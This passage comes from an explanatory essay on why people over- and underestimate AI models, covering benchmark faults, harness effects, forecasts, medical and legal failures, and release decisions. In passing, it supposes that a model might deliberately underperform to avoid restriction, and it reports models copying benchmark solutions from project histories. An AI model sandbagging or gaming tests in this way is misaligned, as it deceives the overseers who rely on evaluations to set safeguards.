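Three of the four kinds of fault can make a capable model fail. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests require unnecessary details and some descriptions leave out requirements. Other descriptions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a project called OpenLibrary, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

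The fourth kind of fault, low-coverage tests, makes the score too high instead of too low. These tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

Models can therefore pass some of the tasks that the engineers judged broken. A model that failed all 249 of them could have scored at most 65.9%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105. Low coverage was the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other faults. It might have guessed the missing detail, remembered it from training or looked it up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's record of past changes.

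That decision helped a model that the benchmark had apparently underrated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. When a different test replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. The new test may happen to suit GPT-5.5, but a buyer who had relied on the old index would have had a poor reason for preferring Claude Code.

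OpenAI had an interest in the audit's outcome, since its own model had done badly. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. On the other hand, nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

### The same model in different software

Even a test with perfect questions can underrate a model if the elicitation is weak. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, examples and computation to bring out what a model can do. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions.

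On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

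OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from turn to turn and had old material summarised instead of dropped. The model's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had chosen a plain harness so that it could compare models on equal terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings because any customer can use them and OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test. Chollet would still reject a harness built to solve the benchmark. Using different settings for each developer's model makes comparisons less equal, but Chollet accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

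In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results, shown here with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
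|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points. With the Provider Adapter, the extra effort made almost no difference, because the model's score was already close to perfect at medium effort. Maximum effort also cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. A tester who chose medium effort to save money would have spent nearly twice as much and recorded a much lower score.

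The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is the wrong conclusion to draw from these figures. The Provider Adapter let the model keep what it had already worked out, but didn't supply the rules of any game. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, though on a different set of games, so most of the 99.9% probably depends on the model. But Constantin is right to object if anyone quotes 99.9% without mentioning the harness.

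Which score a customer should use depends on how they will run the model. OpenAI keeps reasoning and summarises old material in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is the better guide to those products. A company whose software discards the reasoning should expect something closer to the lower score unless it changes the software.

A model may also underperform deliberately, for example if it has learned that a high score could lead its developers to restrict it.

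### Impressions that go out of date

An accurate impression of a model becomes an underestimate when a better model replaces it. METR tracks how quickly models improve by measuring their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

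If that rate continues, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

in t months. That is about 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. Someone who last tried a leading model a year ago may therefore have in mind a model that could handle tasks only a tenth as long. For a person who wants help with ten-minute jobs, this may hardly matter, because the older model could already do most of them. The error is largest for jobs that the old model nearly always failed and the new one usually completes.

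The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

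Horizons on real work also appear to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that use newer models' general benchmark scores to extend METR's measure to them. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So a manager who reads "27 hours" and gives a model a three-day project of any kind is likely to overestimate it, even if an impression formed last year would underestimate it.

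Mathematics is an even sharper example of rapid change. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

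The revision can't explain much of that rise. Even if half of the original problems had been faulty and the best model of July 2025 had failed all of those, it would have solved only about 10% of the sound ones.

Even people who still use AI can have an outdated impression of it if they use free or smaller versions. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced access for paid ChatGPT plans and business customers but didn't mention the free plan. The gap between versions can be large. In the test of obscure programming languages described earlier, GPT-5.4 solved almost every problem and GPT-5.4 mini only about a third, so someone who knew only the mini version could have judged it accurately and still greatly underrated the full model.

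Ordinary use may also give people few chances to see what has improved. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. Both impressions could be accurate, since a person who asks for recipes and polite emails will notice little difference between a model with a one-hour horizon and one with a 27-hour horizon.

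### Experts' forecasts and the outcomes

Professional forecasters know about new models and still sometimes underestimate them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's middle estimate was 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

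Seven weeks after the January forecast, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

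The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the March one. The comparison is rough because METR had replaced the tasks with harder ones. But if the new figure is uncertain by the same factor of 2.3, the true horizon would be at most about 62 hours. So Cotra may have been nearly right in January and overcorrected after one surprising result.

METR's tests may also have been too easy to show how capable the strongest models are. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

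Forecasters also clearly underestimated how long a task models could complete without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they gave a median estimate that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports their September test of that model, which put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The model did too well on their tasks for a more precise estimate, but even the low end of the range is above the 2028 forecast.

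Forecasts that are too low for programming and mathematics may be less so for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Developers have deliberately worked on them, and because software can check the answers, it is easy to reward a model for good ones during training. Models have advanced less where checking takes judgement. In METR's latest tests, for example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Someone who raises their estimate of a model's legal advice because of its results in mathematics could easily raise it too much.

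### Whether strange mistakes lead experts to underrate models

Some people who work with models all day think the models' mistakes distort experts' judgement. A model may solve a hard problem and then invent a requirement nobody mentioned, or fail at a task almost identical to one it has just done well. These mistakes stand out because people would rarely make them. As a model improves, users expect more of it, and each remaining mistake annoys them more. So they spend their time on its flaws, fail to notice how much it has improved, and expect too little of the next model.

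Selective memory could produce such an error. Suppose a user remembers one in five of a model's successes and four in five of its failures. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, then for every 100 attempts the user remembers 19 successes and 4 failures, so the model seems to succeed 83% of the time. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would seem to succeed 27% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time would seem to succeed 96% of the time. If these rates of recall stayed the same, the error would shrink as models improved. For the argument to work, failures would have to become much more memorable as they become rarer, which is plausible but hard to confirm without measuring what users remember.

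The experiments described earlier support the first step of the argument. The parents who saw a chatbot's stranger errors lost more confidence in it and were less likely to choose it afterwards. People also revised their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. But these participants weren't experts, and each saw only a few answers. Long experience could make someone either more or less forgiving of odd mistakes.

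Most of the evidence about experts suggests that they overrate language models. Machine-learning researchers greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, and so did the programmers, even though they had seen every mistake the models made. Cotra's low forecast came from extending a trend line, not from dwelling on flaws.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, has spent years drawing attention to their mistakes, but he has also responded to good results. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that the model looks impressive and that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance". He doubts that its success in the puzzle games will carry over to open-ended work, and says that the key question is how robust the ability is. His years of attention to errors didn't prevent a favourable judgement, though a single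 critic proves little about experts in general.

Those doubts about open-ended work have some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. METR noticed similar problems in Mythos 5, which occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. An expert who remembers such failures may accurately estimate the model's reliability on that kind of work, but would be wrong to conclude that it can't solve a hard problem with a clear answer.

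### Agreeing about the present and disagreeing about the future

People can agree about what a model can do now and still expect very different things of its successors. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

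The two groups agree about the present, but both could be wrong. Someone could check their answers today against models' success rates on particular tasks, though nobody can check the forecast about a Nobel-level discovery that way before 2030. If AI can make one by then, most of the public will have expected too little, and if it can't, nearly all of the staff will have expected too much. A member of the public who says no disagrees with Anthropic's staff about the future, but hasn't necessarily underestimated any existing model.

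Other differences in the survey may reflect people's jobs rather than disagreement about AI, since each person was answering about their own work. American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, on average, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%. A nurse who says 20% and a programmer who says 80% could both be right, especially if AI keeps improving fastest at programming.

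Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Differences in their jobs may explain part of this gap too, as may the staff's better access to models and their greater experience with them. People can also overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR suspected of the technical workers it surveyed. Anthropic's staff have further reasons for optimism, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success.

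Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap beyond a single company, between AI experts and the public. On forecasts of AI's abilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

Even the public expects AI to keep advancing. Researchers put each person's answers to Anthropic's survey into an economic model, and the typical result for the public was American economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the usual rate. For the staff it was 17.1%. Both groups saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. The researchers think the two groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but different experiences of what it can do.

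## What wrong estimates do to decisions

A wrong belief about a model does harm only if it changes what someone does. A manager who thinks a model gets 95% of its tasks right, when it gets 91% right, may still be correct to use it. In another office, the same error could lead a manager to use a model that isn't worth using, depending on how valuable a right answer is there and how much harm a wrong one does.

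### The decision threshold

Suppose that a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, both compared with doing without the model. If the model's success rate is s, the average result of giving it a task is

sG − (1 − s)L = (G + L)(s − t), where t = L/(G + L).

A user gains on average from giving tasks to a model only if its success rate is above a certain threshold. If the user gains $10 from each success and loses $90 from each failure, the threshold is 90%. A user who believes the model succeeds 95% of the time expects to gain an average of $5 per task. If it really succeeds 80% of the time, the user loses an average of $10 per task.

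*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, for example by inappropriately delegating decisions to them. With these stakes, delegating is a mistake at any success rate below 90%, even one that would be considered high in other settings.

An underestimate can also be expensive. Someone who believes the model succeeds 70% of the time will do the work themselves. If it would have succeeded 96% of the time, they give up $6 per task. The table shows four users with the same threshold.

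| Believed success rate | True success rate | Choice | Average result per task | Result of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Delegate | −$10 | $0 |
| 95% | 91% | Delegate | +$1 | +$1 |
| 70% | 96% | Don't delegate | $0 | +$6 |
| 70% | 80% | Don't delegate | $0 | $0 |

Only the users in the first and third rows lose anything by their mistake, because their belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The user in the first row will probably discover the mistake, since one task in five goes wrong, but the user in the third row may never discover it, because nobody sees the answers the model would have given.

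The success rate a model needs to be worth using can vary enormously between tasks. If someone wants ideas for a wedding speech, a good one might be worth $10 and a bad one might waste 50 cents' worth of reading time, so only about 5% of the ideas need to be good. The same model can therefore be good enough for the speech and much too unreliable for a tax return.

People can misjudge the stakes as well as the success rate. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use versions of a financial adviser program that varied in how human-like they were. Among participants who knew little about finance, and so were least able to spot bad advice, those who found the program more human-like trusted its competence more and therefore thought its advice less risky to follow. Among participants who knew a lot, those who found it more human-like saw more risk.

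Checking the answers can lower the success rate at which a model is worth using. If a check costs C and catches every mistake, a wrong answer costs only C. The average result is then sG − C, which is positive whenever s is above C/G. With a $3 check, the threshold falls from 90% to 30%, and the model that lost $10 per task at an 80% success rate now gains $5. The user's estimate can also be much less accurate, because any success rate above 30% leads to the same choice.

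Reading an answer carefully is rarely enough to tell whether it is right. In the experiments described earlier, people who read a model's explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Checking an answer properly means comparing it with a separate source, such as a receipt or a court's own records.

### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, measured both the gain and the harm from using a model at work. In 2023 the researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group one of two assignments. Some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and the rest could use GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting. The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between what the model can and can't do. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that look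 equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

One assignment, inside the frontier, consisted of 18 small tasks for a shoe company, from thinking up a product to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved the most.

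The other assignment was outside it. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in the interviews showed that it was wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received the introduction. Overall, GPT-4 made the consultants 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Graders preferred the writing of consultants who used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong.

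The experiment shows that professionals who could mostly solve a problem themselves did worse when they had a fluent assistant that couldn't solve it. The short introduction to prompting didn't protect them, and may have made them more confident. The 19 points don't measure the average harm from using GPT-4 in consulting, because the researchers designed this assignment so that the model would get it wrong. They also didn't ask the consultants how often they expected GPT-4 to be right, so the results can't show whether the consultants misjudged the model or failed to check its answers.

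GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve the brand problem easily, but its limits would still be hard to see. A firm that judged GPT-4 by the press releases it wrote would have given it the brand analysis too, as the human generalization function predicts. In METR's trial, software developers using models from early 2025 made a similar mistake when they thought AI had sped them up, though it had slowed them down.

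### Medical advice to the public

A randomised study of medical advice also found a wide gap between what models could do and what people got from them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home, drawn from ten scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the problem. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

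Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service's website. The study ran from August to October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone (%) | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant (%) | Chose the right course of action, alone (%) |
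|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone averaged 94.9%. People without a model did better than those participants. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhere near 45% of them succeeded. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as those without one.

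Many participants left out important symptoms when they talked to the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in just seven of those 16. As the table shows, the models therefore mentioned a relevant condition much less often than they did alone. Even when a model mentioned one, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

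The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The difference between 94.9% and 34.5% exaggerates how much better the models were. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models tested alone also received a complete written case, which a person at home doesn't have. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models chose from the same five options. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, about 12 points more often than the people using them, so they too would have sent many patients to the wrong place.

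Anyone who had predicted these results from a benchmark would have been badly wrong. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the participants who used that model for the matching scenario answered correctly. Using a language model to play the patient didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they found different scenarios difficult than real people did.

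*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that evaluations leave out the step in which a doctor asks questions and turns a patient's complaint into a usable description. It cites an older study of 80 new hospital outpatients, in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and the interview matched the final one in 66 cases. A test that starts from a complete description therefore leaves out much of the doctor's work.

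The models in this study are two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users will benefit. In evaluations from 2026, models still made dangerous mistakes on their own. The paper on medical consultation cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which the system rated more than half of the emergencies as problems that could wait 24 to 48 hours. When relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

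*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers most often, but all three models made major safety errors, particularly in urgent cases. The comparison didn't involve patients using the models, so it doesn't show whether the gap between models and users has narrowed.

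*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence that models improve doctors' diagnoses in realistic settings as limited and mixed. The two trials in the first section also had mixed results, with doctors clearly benefiting only in the one where they and the model first assessed each case separately. A hospital therefore has to test how doctors and the model work together, including how they share their findings.

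### Invented court cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They represented Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the main filing with ChatGPT's help, and Peter LoDuca signed it. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

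Schwartz testified that he was "operating under the false perception" that ChatGPT couldn't make up cases. He had searched for the full text of one decision, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and couldn't find it. This should have warned him, but someone who is certain that a program can't invent cases will explain a failed search in some other way. Schwartz told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up," so he wondered whether the case was unpublished or hard to obtain.

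The checks also failed, even though Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. LoDuca read the filing for style but none of the decisions it cited, relying on a colleague of more than 25 years. If he had read Varghese, he would have had good reason to be suspicious. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish", and its story changes halfway through from a man's wrongful death to a missed flight.

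The court had given the lawyers an extra month, so haste is a poor explanation for the fake citations. A wrong estimate of the model explains how the citations got into the filing, but not why the two lawyers stood by them until late May. Avianca's lawyers had reported two weeks after the filing that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the court had then ordered copies. Judge Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

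Courts have dealt with many such filings since. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

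The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. This is plausible, especially since the decline comes as more lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

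The recent figures may still rise. The four quarters account for 1,390 cases, leaving 944 from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so more than 200 of the older cases seem to have been found after that.

Charlotin's count can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. It leaves out invented cases that no court noticed, and it grows when judges and opponents check more carefully. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

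It also doesn't record what each person believed about the software. By 2026, few lawyers could think that a chatbot never invents cases, so a failure to check its output is a likelier explanation for recent filings than it was for Schwartz's. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that most came from solo practices or small firms. These lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check their work, but it is hard to tell whether they are more careless than others without knowing what share of all filings comes from such practices.

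Some lawyers may have trusted a product more because a legal publisher sold it. Two of the April 2026 cases in Charlotin's database name CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé, both research tools for lawyers. A second reader is no protection if that person also assumes someone else has looked up the cases. On 5 May, the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled in a case where, according to the database, both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on false material. The court cancelled the judge's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

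### A city's chatbot and a bank's voice bot

New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following year. In their tests, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it couldn't correctly state the minimum wage.

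The journalists found these mistakes by asking ordinary questions, so the city could have found them before the launch. Comparing the product's answers to thirty common questions with answers from the city's own lawyers would probably have been enough. Because the city didn't do this check, a wrong estimate went uncorrected until the public was using the product.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the faults in New York City's chatbot but kept it online, saying it had to be used in the real world to improve. The city also told visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. A business owner who followed that warning would have had to look up every rule elsewhere, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

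Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* describes the wider digital project as poorly managed, so weak management may have contributed to the failure as much as faith in the technology. A more accurate estimate of the chatbot's abilities in 2023 could have prevented the launch, but the city kept it running for nearly two years after getting good evidence of its problems.

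In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. By August it had withdrawn the cuts and apologised, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The workers' union reported that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

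It is less clear that the bank overestimated the voice bot. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports the claim that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. This could be true even though the staff were busier. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, the staff would still have 1,000 more to answer. In that case, the bank would have forecast the workload wrongly. Either way, it would have found the problem by comparing the staff's calls and overtime before and after it introduced the bot. The speed of the reversal suggests that the bank had decided too hastily, though pressure from the union, which had taken the dispute to a tribunal, probably contributed to the reversal too.

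### Safety and release decisions

Developers also use capability estimates to decide whether a model is safe to release. Leading companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If a model scores above a certain level, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or delays the release. If the score understates the model's abilities, the company may release it with too little protection.

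OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to avoid this mistake. The company used programming tasks to judge how far its models could act on their own, one of the risks it tracked. In August 2024, it warned that faulty problems in the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems but 33.2% of those that remained after experts removed the faulty ones. OpenAI's later audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed that many faults can survive even a careful review.

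The decision threshold can show how much a weak test matters. Suppose a company gains 1 unit if it releases a harmless model without extra safeguards, and loses 30 if the model is dangerous. It should release a model this way only if the probability that the model is harmless is above 30/31, or 96.8%. Suppose also that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that the company's test clears 90% of the harmless ones. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, then out of 1,000 models it clears 810 harmless ones and 20 dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has a 97.6% probability of being harmless, which is above the threshold, so the company can release it without extra safeguards.

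Now suppose the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, because the testers used poor software or because many of the tasks are broken. It still clears 810 harmless models, but also 60 dangerous ones. A model that passes now has only a 93.1% chance of being harmless, which is too low for release. A company that wrongly believes its test catches 80% of dangerous models will release it anyway.

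Differences of this size in what a test detects are realistic. A different harness more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on puzzle games. If those games had measured a dangerous ability, the choice of software could have decided whether the model counted as dangerous. A test can also be so easy that it can't rule anything out, as METR's was for Claude Mythos 5.

Scores that are too high cause the opposite mistake. If questions from a biology test have leaked into the training data, a model may seem able to guide someone through dangerous laboratory work when it has only memorised some answers. The company might then delay a useful model, or train it to refuse harmless questions from medical researchers. In this example, delaying a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one, so a company that doubts its tests should set the alarm level lower. But the harm from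 false alarms still adds up if they happen with most new models.

Overestimating a model's ability is more dangerous when that ability is supposed to protect people. Companies use some models to monitor others and block harmful requests. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the attacks in a test, partly because its training data included similar ones, but only 70% of new attacks. It will miss 300 out of 1,000 new attacks, when the company expected it to miss 50.

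### A trial on one's own tasks

The most direct way to guard against a wrong estimate is to try the model on the tasks in question, as the bookkeeper in the first section did by checking a sample of invoices. Even if the model makes no mistakes in the trial, people can use the result to work out how high its error rate might still be.

If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of 30 in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A user who sees 30 error-free cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. In general, this upper limit is about 3/n after n error-free cases, so the user needs about 300 to be equally confident that the error rate is below 1%. A single mistake raises the limit to about 15% for 30 cases and about 1.6% for 300.

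Thirty error-free cases are just enough evidence for a user whose decision threshold is 90%. But a user who demands a perfect record will reject many good models. A model that succeeds 95% of the time is well above the threshold, yet it has only a 21% chance of completing 30 cases without an error. Someone who rejected it after one mistake would lose $5 per task at the stakes used earlier.

A user who only wants the best average result can use a gentler rule. If all success rates seemed equally likely before the trial, the best estimate after n cases is

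(number of successes + 1) / (n + 2).

With 28 successes out of 30, this gives 29/32, or about 91%, so delegating is still worthwhile on average. The stricter rule suits a hospital or bank that needs strong evidence before taking any risk, while the more lenient one suits someone who can stop using the model as soon as the results are poor.

Both calculations work only if the user chooses cases that are representative of the work the model will get, including the awkward ones. If a tenth of the bookkeeper's invoices are in foreign currencies, a representative trial of 300 will include only about 30 of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those 30, the trial can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10% on foreign invoices.

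The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the model gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices right. The trial then amounts to 30 cases, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. The bookkeeper should take one or two invoices from each of many suppliers.

A trial's result also applies only while the model stays the same. A company may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a new prompt or search tool can change the success rate too. The bookkeeper can keep the invoices and repeat the trial after each change. If other people will use the model, they should take part in the trial, since Bean and colleagues' results would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested only the models.

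A trial also depends on accurate marking. Someone should write down the right answer before seeing the model's, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. This takes time, but the trial can run alongside normal work. For a few weeks, the bookkeeper can assign the invoices as usual while the model does the same ones separately, and then check only those where the two disagree. This misses invoices that both get wrong in the same way, so the bookkeeper should also check a few where they agree.

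### Predicting success from a task's demands

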